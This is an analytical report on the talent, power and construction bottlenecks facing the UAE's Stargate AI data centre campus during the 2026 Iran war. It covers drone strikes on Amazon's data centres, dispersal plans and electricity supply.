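# Talent, power and deployment bottlenecks in the UAE's AI buildout during the Iran war

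## What the executives said in May 2026 and the project they were discussing

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest groups of AI data centres outside the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the project, and American firms supply most of the technology. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states, more at the UAE than at any other. Work on the project has continued during the attacks.

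Until May 2026, Gulf governments had concentrated on obtaining GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. On 12 May the news outlet Semafor published remarks by two executives who saw wider problems. Paul Bloch, co-founder of the Californian data storage company DDN, listed four constraints on progress: having the right data centres, enough power, the expertise to deploy the machines, and GPUs. "It's all of it at once," he said. Separately, an unnamed executive at G42 said the Iran conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE.

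Deployment here means the work of turning delivered chips into an AI system that people use. Engineers have to mount and wire the machines, connect them to storage, install the software and adapt the system to a customer's data. DDN sells products for one part of this work. G42 is a customer, and DDN also works in the UAE with Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, and with Aleria, an Emirati AI infrastructure and software company. Aleria belongs to International Holding Company, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

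Bloch's company sells storage, so it gains if buyers believe that GPUs alone are not enough and that they need complete systems and expert help, which is close to what he said. His account of delays is more credible, because he has little to gain from telling a reporter that his customers' projects are running late, and his company sees delays first-hand when it installs equipment. He also said that large data centres had become much more expensive to build.

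The G42 executive's remark is harder to weigh because the speaker is anonymous. An unnamed employee can be franker than the company, but readers can't tell whether this one recruits engineers or only heard about the problem from colleagues. G42 has been calmer in its official statements, telling Reuters in September that work on its main project was progressing as planned, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Semafor's article gives no figures for any of the shortages, such as megawatts missing, weeks lost or job offers refused.

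Other executives were more cheerful in public that week. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, Essaid's report of 11 May, covered an industry event in Abu Dhabi where Bloch appeared with Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, and Marc Domenech, a regional vice president at Nvidia. A shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips, which Essaid described as the UAE's first, had arrived the Friday before. Domenech rejected the idea that the war was slowing investment ("I think it's the opposite"), and Leandri argued that it was speeding up demand for "sovereign" AI, meaning systems whose data and machines stay under national law. Both men sell such systems. They were talking about orders, so their account does not contradict what the G42 executive said about finding people to fill them. If both accounts are right, the war worsened the staff shortage by increasing orders while reducing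 the number of people available to fill them.

### The campus and its terms

The largest project behind these remarks is the UAE–US AI Campus. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres on a 10-square-mile site and operate them with several American companies. Builders measure data centres by electrical power because the power supply limits how many chips can run there. The campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power. The two governments presented it as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for online services to respond without much delay.

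A week later six companies announced the first project on the campus, Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a statement on the president's website, G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, then its newest, and Cisco would supply the network equipment and security. The partners named the Japanese investor SoftBank as a participant but did not specify its role. G42 would also pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Reuters later put the cost of the whole cluster at $30 billion.

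Only the first 200 megawatts (MW) had a published deadline. The partners expected this phase, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus, to go live in 2026. IEEE ComSoc gave the end of that year as the deadline and noted that the companies had not settled the rest. When an executive says that shortages are delaying progress, outsiders can therefore measure a delay against a published deadline only for this phase. Construction began in 2025, and in September 2026 the first phase was still due that year.

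In exchange for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its ties with China in AI and to invest in the Stargate data centres that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building in the United States, as The Straits Times noted. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* linked that investment to a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE also accepted rules that give first claim on the computing power to American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, and to cloud providers that the governments approve. It undertook to check customers' identities and stop anyone diverting the technology.

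CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper by researchers at a Washington think tank who visited the country in late 2024, recorded an earlier assurance about China. A G42 representative said the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, said its staff had watched Huawei equipment being stripped out. The researchers still doubted that the break was complete, partly because G42's Chinese shareholdings had reportedly moved to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. They also found that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data centre capacity than its deal with Microsoft covered. G42 then held 60% of Khazna, which builds its data centres, and the state telecoms company e& held the rest.

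Six people familiar with the plans for the campus told Reuters in September 2026 that the authorities were revising them. Four of the six said the single site planned in May 2025 would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase was to stay at the original site.

### The war in the UAE, February to December 2026

Iranian missiles and drones reached the UAE within hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February. Through March they hit or scattered debris over airports, ports, oil and gas sites and homes, and drones damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the country. Schools moved lessons online. The International Institute for Strategic Studies counted more than 3,000 drone and ballistic missile attacks on the UAE before the April ceasefire, and air defences stopped most of them, according to ABC News' *United Arab Emirates says military solutions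 offer no quick off-ramps to crisis* (2026).

Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire between the United States and Iran on 8 April, which Washington later extended indefinitely. DW's *Dubai's image as a financial hub faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that on 4 May, while the truce was in force, a drone struck the oil complex at Fujairah, on the UAE's east coast, just as flights and business travel were recovering. The UAE's defence ministry said it had engaged 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones from Iran that day and that three people were moderately injured, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). Semafor published its article eight days later, when engineers considering jobs in Abu Dhabi had both the month-old truce and the recent attack to weigh.

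Prospects then improved for a while. On 12 June, Xinhua's *UAE, Iran hold face-to-face talks to ease tensions* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior security officials from the two countries had met in person for the first time since the war began. The truce collapsed on 8 July. Kuwait and Bahrain came under regular barrages for the rest of the month, though Dubai's population had by then passed its pre-war level, as Oman Observer's *'No other option'* (2026) reported. The UAE was also attacked, and Pavithran's *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* described its defences in action again on 12 July.

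August was mostly quieter. Residents of Dubai and Sharjah received a missile alert on 18 August and an all-clear soon afterwards, according to The National's *UAE air defence systems respond to missile threat* (2026). Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026) reports that the air force intercepted the drone on 31 August, a day after American strikes ended a lull of about a month. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, told a security forum on 1 November that the country did not want another round of fighting but was prepared for one.

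The war was still unsettled in early December. The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum in June aimed at ending it, but by 23 November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The immediate dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, which links the Persian Gulf to the open sea and on which the main ports of Abu Dhabi and Dubai depend. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that Iran regarded its seven conditions for reopening the strait as non-negotiable, that tankers there were still being attacked, and that an American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. President Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. The G42 executive was speaking at an earlier stage of the conflict, which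 has since flared up and subsided without ending, so the remark alone is not enough to establish how willing people were to come in October or November.

### Megawatts, terawatt-hours and IT power

Discussions of the campus use both megawatts and terawatt-hours (TWh). Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, and terawatt-hours measure energy, the total it uses over time. A site that draws 1 GW without pause uses 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Real sites use somewhat less because their computers don't always run at full capacity. A country can generate enough energy over a year and still lack enough power on a hot August afternoon, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

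A further distinction is between IT power, which the computers themselves draw, and the total power of the site, which includes cooling and losses. Engineers call the ratio of total use to computer use the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.3, every 100 MW of computers needs 130 MW from the grid. The partners in Stargate UAE announced a 1 GW cluster and a first phase of 200 MW without specifying which kind of power they meant, and the choice makes a large difference to what the grid has to supply:

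| Announced size | If it means total power | If it means IT power, at a PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, 200 MW | 200 MW, or 1.8 TWh a year | 260 MW, or 2.3 TWh a year |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 1 GW, or 8.8 TWh a year | 1.3 GW, or 11.4 TWh a year |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 5 GW, or 43.8 TWh a year | 6.5 GW, or 56.9 TWh a year |

At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If that quarter is the 43.8 TWh that 5 GW would use in a year, national demand is about 175 TWh a year. If the 5 GW is IT power, the share would rise to nearly a third.

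### What counts as a bottleneck

Bloch named four shortages, but at any one moment a site usually has a single bottleneck: the input whose shortage limits output now, so that more of any other input would not help. Suppose a site has buildings for 200 MW of computers, power for 150 MW, chips for 100 MW and staff able to run 80 MW, all in IT power. Each megawatt of working computers needs all four, so the site delivers the smallest of the four numbers, 80 MW. (The units have to match. A grid connection of 150 MW in total would run only about 115 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.3.)

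| Case | Buildings | Power | Chips | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 150 | 100 | 80 | 80 MW |
| After buying more chips | 200 | 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 MW |
| After hiring instead | 200 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 100 MW |
| After doing both | 200 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 120 MW |

Buying chips won't raise output here until the site has more people to run them. Hiring raises output by 20 MW, and then chips become the limit. After a year of this, a manager will remember being short of staff, then chips, then staff again, and might fairly describe the problem as all of it at once.

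Bloch's phrase also fits a site whose inputs are short by similar amounts. If a site had buildings for 100 MW, power for 98, chips for 95 and staff for 92, even a huge recruitment drive would add only 3 MW, and reaching 200 MW would require roughly doubling everything. Or he may have been generalising across customers, one of whom had empty halls while another had chips in storage. It is unclear from Semafor's brief quotation which he meant. The remedies differ because money and attention can be concentrated on a single bottleneck, while several near-equal shortages require a slower expansion of every input.

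The same reasoning applies to the G42 executive's claim. The war may well have discouraged skilled workers without reducing the campus's capacity, if it had staff to spare or if its chips were late anyway. Evidence that workers stayed away therefore does not by itself show that staffing was the bottleneck. Unused halls or chips would be better evidence. Empty halls with power would suggest a shortage of chips or of people to install them, while chips waiting in a warehouse would rule out a chip shortage.

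Real projects are more flexible than the example. A company can fly in a supplier's engineers, train local ones or pay for overtime, and a newer chip may do more computing with the same electricity. A shortage of workers seldom puts a fixed limit on a site's capacity, but it delays the opening because the available crews take longer to finish each hall.

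## Building the data centres and protecting them from attack

Bloch's list of shortages began with suitable data centres. Ordinary ones are seldom suitable for AI because their wiring and cooling cannot handle the machines' power draw and heat. The computers sit in racks, cabinets a little taller than a person. A rack of ordinary servers draws perhaps 5 to 15 kilowatts, and fans can cool it with chilled air. A rack of GB300 systems, the kind Nvidia is to supply to Stargate UAE, holds 72 GPUs, weighs well over a tonne and draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, about as much as 50 electric kettles. Nvidia packs the chips this tightly because GPUs working on the same model constantly exchange data, and short cables inside a rack carry more data with less delay than links between racks.

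Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a second circuit of pipes, which leads to chillers or large fans outside the building. This outdoor equipment works hardest on summer afternoons, when the temperature in Abu Dhabi can go above 45°C.

Power arrives at high voltage, and a substation beside the data halls steps it down. Batteries keep the computers running for the first moments of a power cut, until diesel generators start. Owners can seldom add all this to an older data centre, whose floors, pipes and transformers suit much lighter and cooler machines, so most large AI sites are new.

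The Gulf seemed a good place to build data centres. Developers in parts of Europe and the United States faced full power grids, slow permits and local opposition, while a Gulf government could arrange land, energy, planning and finance together, as Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* explains.

### From cleared land to a working hall

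Crews first clear and level the land, then pour foundations, put up a steel frame and close the roof. Meanwhile the developer orders the equipment with the longest delivery times, chiefly transformers, generators and chillers. Electricians and pipefitters then fit out the interior, the utility connects the substation, and engineers test the power and cooling, usually with heaters that simulate the computers' load. Finally, technicians install the racks, connect them to the liquid-cooling circuit, run thousands of fibre-optic cables between them and look for faulty parts until the cluster works as one machine.

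Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest AI sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, assumes by default that an American data centre will start operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Those 150 days cover fitting out the building and installing the racks and network. If no cooling or power equipment is visible by then, Epoch postpones its estimated start date until some appears.

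Most of this last stage happens under a roof, so satellite pictures can show whether the chillers have arrived but not whether anyone is available to wire the racks. The pictures are therefore least useful for the stage at which a shortage of specialists would do the most harm. The finishing date is also uncertain, because some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power and others wait until the computers are online.

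### Progress at Stargate UAE

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the partners announced the project, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch expects each building to supply 100 MW of IT power. The combined 200 MW implies the higher of the two grid estimates for the first phase, about 260 MW.

In October G42 said that work was well under way and that the full 1 GW, which Khazna is building in five phases, would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The technology site tbreak, summarising the same update, wrote that the design was final, equipment with long delivery times had started to arrive, and mechanical and electrical work was nearly complete. The claim about mechanical and electrical work probably referred to design or contracts, because a satellite image from 16 November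 shows both buildings only partly built. Epoch found no clear sign in the image that work on other buildings had begun.

On 5 December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investment company Mubadala, set a more precise deadline, telling a conference that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By the time he spoke, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, and over 5,000 people were working on the site, according to The National (2025).

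That deadline slipped. In June 2026 the expected date was only "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that by early September Khazna described the first 200 MW as on track for the fourth quarter.

| When | Whose forecast | First 200 MW | Full 1 GW |
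|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The partners | 2026 | None |
| October 2025 | G42 | 2026 | In three years |
| December 2025 | Al Mubarak | Third quarter of 2026 | None |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Fourth quarter of 2026 | None |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | December 2026 | January 2028 |

The project could therefore slip by a quarter and still meet its original 2026 target. The war is an obvious possible cause of the delay. Fattah and colleagues report that contractors added measures to protect workers at the height of the attacks, and DW reports that the blockades of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries to the UAE. But neither Khazna nor G42 has publicly blamed the war for the delay, and large buildings often run a few months late in peacetime.

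Epoch based its December estimate on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, an emirate north of Dubai. That project fell more than a year behind schedule and is now also due to open in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but they were going up faster, so Epoch expected both sites to finish together. If the Abu Dhabi crews had only matched Ajman's pace, they would finish between March and June 2027. To meet the December date, they would have to make up the whole gap in a year that included the war.

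If the fit-out takes the usual 150 days, the roofs had to be complete by early July for the halls to open on Epoch's date of 1 December. The truce collapsed on 8 July, so on this schedule nearly all the indoor work, which needs the most specialised crews, fell after the fighting resumed.

Epoch last updated its record on 23 November 2026 and still listed the site as under construction, with no computers running. This is weak evidence that the halls were unfinished, because the newest picture in the record was then a year old. News coverage from the autumn also suggests they were unfinished but does not confirm it. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi* described the first 200 MW as expected in 2026. A newswire release of 17 November, which appeared as IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), described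 it as "supposed to be live this year". No opening had been reported by early December. A report could use another name, since the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate brand for this phase.

The date for the full gigawatt is much less certain. In Epoch's optimistic case, the cluster reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. This assumes that builders started eight more 100 MW halls at once in December 2025 and finish them in a year and a half, as they did the first two. Epoch thinks it more likely that the starts were staggered over several months, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and its median estimate is January 2028. To meet that date, builders had to start the last hall by about July 2026, and no public picture shows whether they did. G42's forecast of three years, counted from October 2025, runs to late 2028, which is later than Epoch's median estimate.

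### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war reached the country's working data centres within days. On 2 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Explosions damaged the structures and cut power, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Customers had trouble with rented computers, file storage and databases (The National, 2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged".

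Two hits did so much damage because of how cloud companies organise their backups. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres that can take over from one another. The UAE region has three. A fire or power cut normally disables one zone and leaves the others running, but the drones disabled two at the same time (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Three of the country's large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported outages. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery service, also went down.

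AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their traffic to Europe, the United States or Asia. Some could not legally do so, because government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian describes these customers as stuck with the outage until the local sites recovered.

Further attacks followed in Bahrain, where AWS confirmed on 24 March that drones had disrupted its service, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In July, after Iran claimed to have hit two Amazon data centres there with missiles, satellite pictures showed damage to both.

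The disruption has lasted far longer than a power cut would. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere from backups or from copies that were still accessible. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised news of its services "in the coming months". Its announcement shows that Tom's Hardware was too optimistic in June, when it judged that data centres hit in the war had largely survived once their owners restored them.

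At least one developer, London-based Pure Data Centre Group, paused all its investments in Middle Eastern projects after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*, citing Ars Technica. Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued, but its owners answer to a government, while a private developer has to satisfy lenders and insurers.

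### Iran's threat and the redesign

In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could also be a target. The caption on its map of the supposed site read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people who knew about the project confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times in September. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. Reuters said the location had not been publicly known until then, but secrecy would have been a poor defence because anyone with satellite pictures can follow a building project of this size.

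Emirati officials had begun to review their plans soon after the first attacks. The six people who described the result to Reuters included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Besides spreading the data centres around the country, the authorities were considering these measures:

- air defences at the sites, with interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their electronics
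- underground halls, and chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's
- blast-resistant concrete
- spare power and cooling systems.

Concrete and burial shield the computers, but chillers, cables and substations remain partly exposed because the site still has to release heat and draw electricity from outside. Spare power and cooling are meant to cover failures in that equipment. They would have been useful in March, when the drones interrupted AWS's electricity as well as damaging walls. Mountains offer the best natural cover, but most of the UAE is flat desert, and the suitable ranges are far from the campus, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and north-east. Fujairah is also vulnerable to attack, as the drone strike on its oil complex in May showed.

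*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, reports that 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones struck something in the war up to 6 May. Soliman concludes from this air defence success rate of about 95% that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

The figures are less comforting for a single large target. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, a volley of 20 has a 64% chance of scoring at least one hit. A local battery that stopped four out of five of the drones that got through would cut that chance to 18%. Soliman discusses whether to build dedicated defences around each cluster or rely on the national shield. He thinks a few points are easier to protect than a whole country, so local defences may be cheaper as well as safer.

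G42 said that work was going as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review to meet standards of security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Both statements are consistent with what the sources said. An industry executive and another person briefed on the matter expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection from air attack, and only the rest of the project to be dispersed. Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1 GW cluster, so the dispersal probably concerns the other 4 GW, on which no construction has been reported. All six sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or how much the changes would affect costs and dates.

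### One site or many

Aleria's chief executive, Leandri, said in May that the company had thought of building one centre but now had to distribute it, "especially for security reasons". Bloch, speaking at the same event, expected customers to have several sites that were "redundant to one another", so that they would not lose all their production and data if they lost one site, as Essaid reports. Bloch's company stands to gain from this, because every additional copy of the data needs storage. But analysts without that interest had predicted the same shift in March, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, which added that companies would have to pay for more storage.

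Dispersing data centres helps mainly by limiting the damage when something the halls share is lost. On a 1 GW campus of ten halls, a hit on the main substation or the high-voltage lines could stop all ten at once, and so could an evacuation or a severed bundle of fibre-optic cables. With five separate sites of 200 MW, any one of these events would stop only a fifth of the computers. An attacker who wanted to disable the whole gigawatt would also have to find five sites and divide the missiles among them. Dispersal does not reduce the damage from a drone that burns out a single 100 MW hall, which would be the same if the hall stood alone.

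If customers need the full gigawatt after one site fails, the owner has to build spare capacity. With *n* equally sized sites, the remaining *n* − 1 must carry 1,000 MW, so each site needs 1,000 ÷ (*n* − 1) MW.

| Number of sites | Size of each | Total to build | Left if one fails | Left if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 0 MW |
| 3 | 500 MW | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
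| 5 | 250 MW | 1,250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW |
| 10 | 111 MW | 1,111 MW | 1,000 MW | 889 MW |

As the number of sites rises, spare capacity costs less and losing two sites at once becomes easier to withstand. AWS's UAE region could cope with losing one of its three zones, but it lost two. Still, an owner is unlikely to leave hundreds of megawatts of scarce chips idle in case of an attack. A more realistic plan is to use all the chips all the time and accept slower service after an attack, while keeping full copies of only the data and the models, because duplicating those takes far less equipment than duplicating the computers.

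How well this works depends on the task. Each site can answer users' questions with its own copy of a model, and traffic can move to the surviving sites within minutes if they have spare capacity. Training a large model is harder to split across sites, because thousands of GPUs have to exchange results at every step. Light takes about a millisecond to travel through 200 km of fibre, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah, while chips in the same hall exchange messages in millionths of a second. Developers have trained models across several sites, but this requires very large fibre links and methods that let the sites communicate less often. A UAE network of medium-sized centres would therefore be better for serving nearby countries, the campus's purpose, than for training the largest models.

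Each site also adds fixed costs. It needs its own substation, ideally with two separate power lines, and its own generators and chillers, with spare capacity for breakdowns. A grid operator may find room for 200 MW in five places sooner than for 1 GW in one, but the added difficulty of construction outweighs this advantage. The thousands of workers on the present site share cranes, concrete plants and housing, which a dispersed project would have to duplicate or move between sites. Any site-specific air defences would also have to be duplicated, unless the smaller sites attracted so little attention that the national shield was enough.

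Dispersal would also make staffing less efficient. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and employees take leave. Suppose that every site, whatever its size, needs at least 20 such posts for technicians, electricians, network engineers and guards. One site would then need at least 100 people and five sites at least 500, although a single large campus would need more than the minimum. Dispersal would therefore increase demand for skilled workers, whom the G42 executive said the war was keeping away.

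The UAE's small size also limits how well it can protect data, because Iranian missiles and drones can reach every part of the country. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that separate zones within one region cannot guarantee that data survives when an attack destroys several of them. Copies abroad would protect it, and AWS's customers recovered largely by moving to other regions. Aleria's customers cannot easily do the same, because they are paying for systems that stay under Emirati law. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to amend their rules to allow foreign backups. Until they do, a bank or ministry that must keep its data in the UAE can spread it only across sites that Iran can hit.

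## Supplying the electricity

Power was second on Bloch's list, even though the UAE exports a lot of energy. In 2024 the country produced almost five times as much oil as it consumed, according to the EIA (2026), the American government's energy statistics agency. But its power stations run mainly on natural gas, and it consumed 23% more gas than it produced. A pipeline from Qatar covers most of the difference. Gas generated 71% of the country's electricity that year, nuclear reactors 23%, and solar and other renewables nearly all the rest.

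A data centre could still lack power even if fuel were plentiful. It also needs enough power stations, high-voltage lines and a substation to serve the site, and a steady supply at every hour, including hot evenings when solar panels produce nothing and air conditioners are still running.

A developer who orders power for a data hall only when construction starts will probably have to leave the finished hall idle for a while. The builders of Stargate UAE expect to finish a hall in about a year and a half. A simple gas turbine plant takes about two years, and a more efficient one about three. Large substation transformers often take more than two years to arrive. Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power station, took almost nine years from the first concrete to the first commercial electricity.

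Suhail al-Mazrouei, the energy minister, raised the problem at a utilities congress in Abu Dhabi 12 days after the campus was unveiled. He said demand from data centres was "overwhelming", "even for a country like us". He was most worried about ageing grids, and warned that neglecting transmission could waste 20% to 30% of the supply, according to Argus' *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025). He was urging governments and utilities to spend more, so he had a reason to state the problem strongly.

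### How much the campus would use

Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* puts the country's total electricity use in 2025 at 173 TWh. Running the 1 GW Stargate cluster all year would add about 5%, or 6.6% with cooling at a PUE of 1.3. The full campus would add between a quarter and a third.

These calculations assume that the computers run at maximum power. Real clusters average perhaps 70% of that, but the grid must still be able to supply the maximum.

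Wood Mackenzie's own forecast is much lower. It has all the UAE's data centres using just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from an estimated 3 TWh in 2025. The increase equals an average draw of about 340 MW, a quarter of what the Stargate cluster would need with cooling. Wood Mackenzie has not published its assumptions, but the table tests which projects would fit within the forecast by adding the electricity use of new computers, at a PUE of 1.3, to the 2025 total. The second row includes 200 MW that Khazna is building for Microsoft, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Middle East chapter comes from the law firm King & Spalding.

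| Running in 2030, besides the data centres of 2025 | At full load | At 70% load |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 5.3 TWh | 4.6 TWh |
| The same plus Microsoft's 200 MW | 7.6 TWh | 6.2 TWh |
| All 1 GW of Stargate UAE, without Microsoft's | 14.4 TWh | 11.0 TWh |
| The whole 5 GW campus, without Microsoft's | 59.9 TWh | 42.9 TWh |

The second row at 70% load comes closest to the forecast, so the analysts may have counted only projects that were already under construction and left out the later phases. Low use of the machines alone cannot explain the gap. The full gigawatt would fit into the forecast only if it ran at 26% of its capacity, which is implausibly low for $30 billion worth of equipment.

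A mistake may also have contributed. Wood Mackenzie describes Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42. That figure matches Microsoft's separate 2024 investment in G42 and is about 5% of the Stargate cluster's cost. If the analysts estimated the project's electricity use from it, they would have missed most of that use.

Chambers dates Wood Mackenzie's forecast to March 2026 and cautions that data centres could take a far larger share of demand, enough to require more gas turbines. If Epoch's median estimate is right and the full gigawatt is running by January 2028, data centres will use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as Wood Mackenzie expects. The forecast is better read as a minimum, covering the data halls that are fairly certain to be completed.

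Wood Mackenzie expects national demand to reach 225 TWh in 2040, an increase of 52 TWh in 15 years. The full campus, including cooling, could use that entire increase, leaving nothing for new homes, factories or desalination plants. Either the campus will still be far from complete in 2040 or the country will need much more electricity than forecast.

### The plants planned for AI

In April 2025, EWEC, the state body that plans and buys Abu Dhabi's power, announced a programme with TAQA, the emirate's main utility company. According to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025), the programme would cost AED 36 billion ($9.8 billion) and consist of a gas plant, a solar and battery project, and new grid links. The gas and solar projects account for roughly $7 billion, leaving more than a quarter for the grid.

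The gas plant, called Al Dhafra, will have a capacity of 1 GW. TAQA owns it outright and will sell its output to EWEC for 24 years. Construction had begun by 30 December 2025, when TAQA completed the financing. Before the war, the trade newsletter MEES gave 2027 as the opening date, and neither company appears to have updated it since.

Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, in which gas drives a turbine and the hot exhaust escapes. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and generates about 50% more electricity from the same gas. TAQA chose the open-cycle design, which is faster to build. At 40% efficiency, Al Dhafra would burn gas equal to nearly 3% of the UAE's 2024 consumption if it ran at full power all year.

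The solar project is the more ambitious of the two. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building it with EWEC, and it combines 5.2 GW of panels with batteries that hold 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The partners want it to deliver 1 GW continuously, or 24 GWh a day. If the panels produce the equivalent of five and a half hours at full power, they generate 28.6 GWh a day. About 9 GWh of that would go straight to the grid during the day. The batteries would need nearly 17 GWh to supply the other 15 hours, because they lose about a tenth of the energy they take in. On these assumptions the project has about 3 GWh to spare. On a short winter day with the equivalent of only four and a half hours, it would fall more than 2 GWh short.

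An early version of the plan allowed for lower output in winter. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cited industry sources who said in December 2024 that a project of almost the same size would provide one gigawatt around the clock only from April to October. Later announcements left out this seasonal limit. A winter shortfall would do little harm in the UAE, because demand for air conditioning falls in those months and gas plants stand idle. Several days of dust or haze in August would be harder to cover.

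The gas plant was apparently meant to cover such days, since one of MEED's sources said planners designed Al Dhafra as backup for the solar project. If so, the two plants guarantee about 1 GW at all hours, and the second gigawatt is available only when the solar project works as planned. Stargate UAE would need 1.3 GW if its announced size refers to the computers alone. The rest of Abu Dhabi's grid would then have to supply the 300 MW beyond the guaranteed 1 GW, which is manageable for an emirate with 25 GW of installed capacity.

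Masdar's schedule looks tight. MEED expected the financing to close by mid-2025, but Masdar (2026) announced the close on 13 July 2026 and kept 2027 as the opening date. The batteries come from different suppliers than MEED had named, and one of them, Sungrow (2026), announced its 7.5 GWh contract in May 2026. The site moved north from Azeezah to a 60-square-kilometre area beside an existing solar farm. MEES reported in July that crews there were still clearing the ground for the panels. To finish by the end of 2027, they would have to install about 300 MW of panels a month from July.

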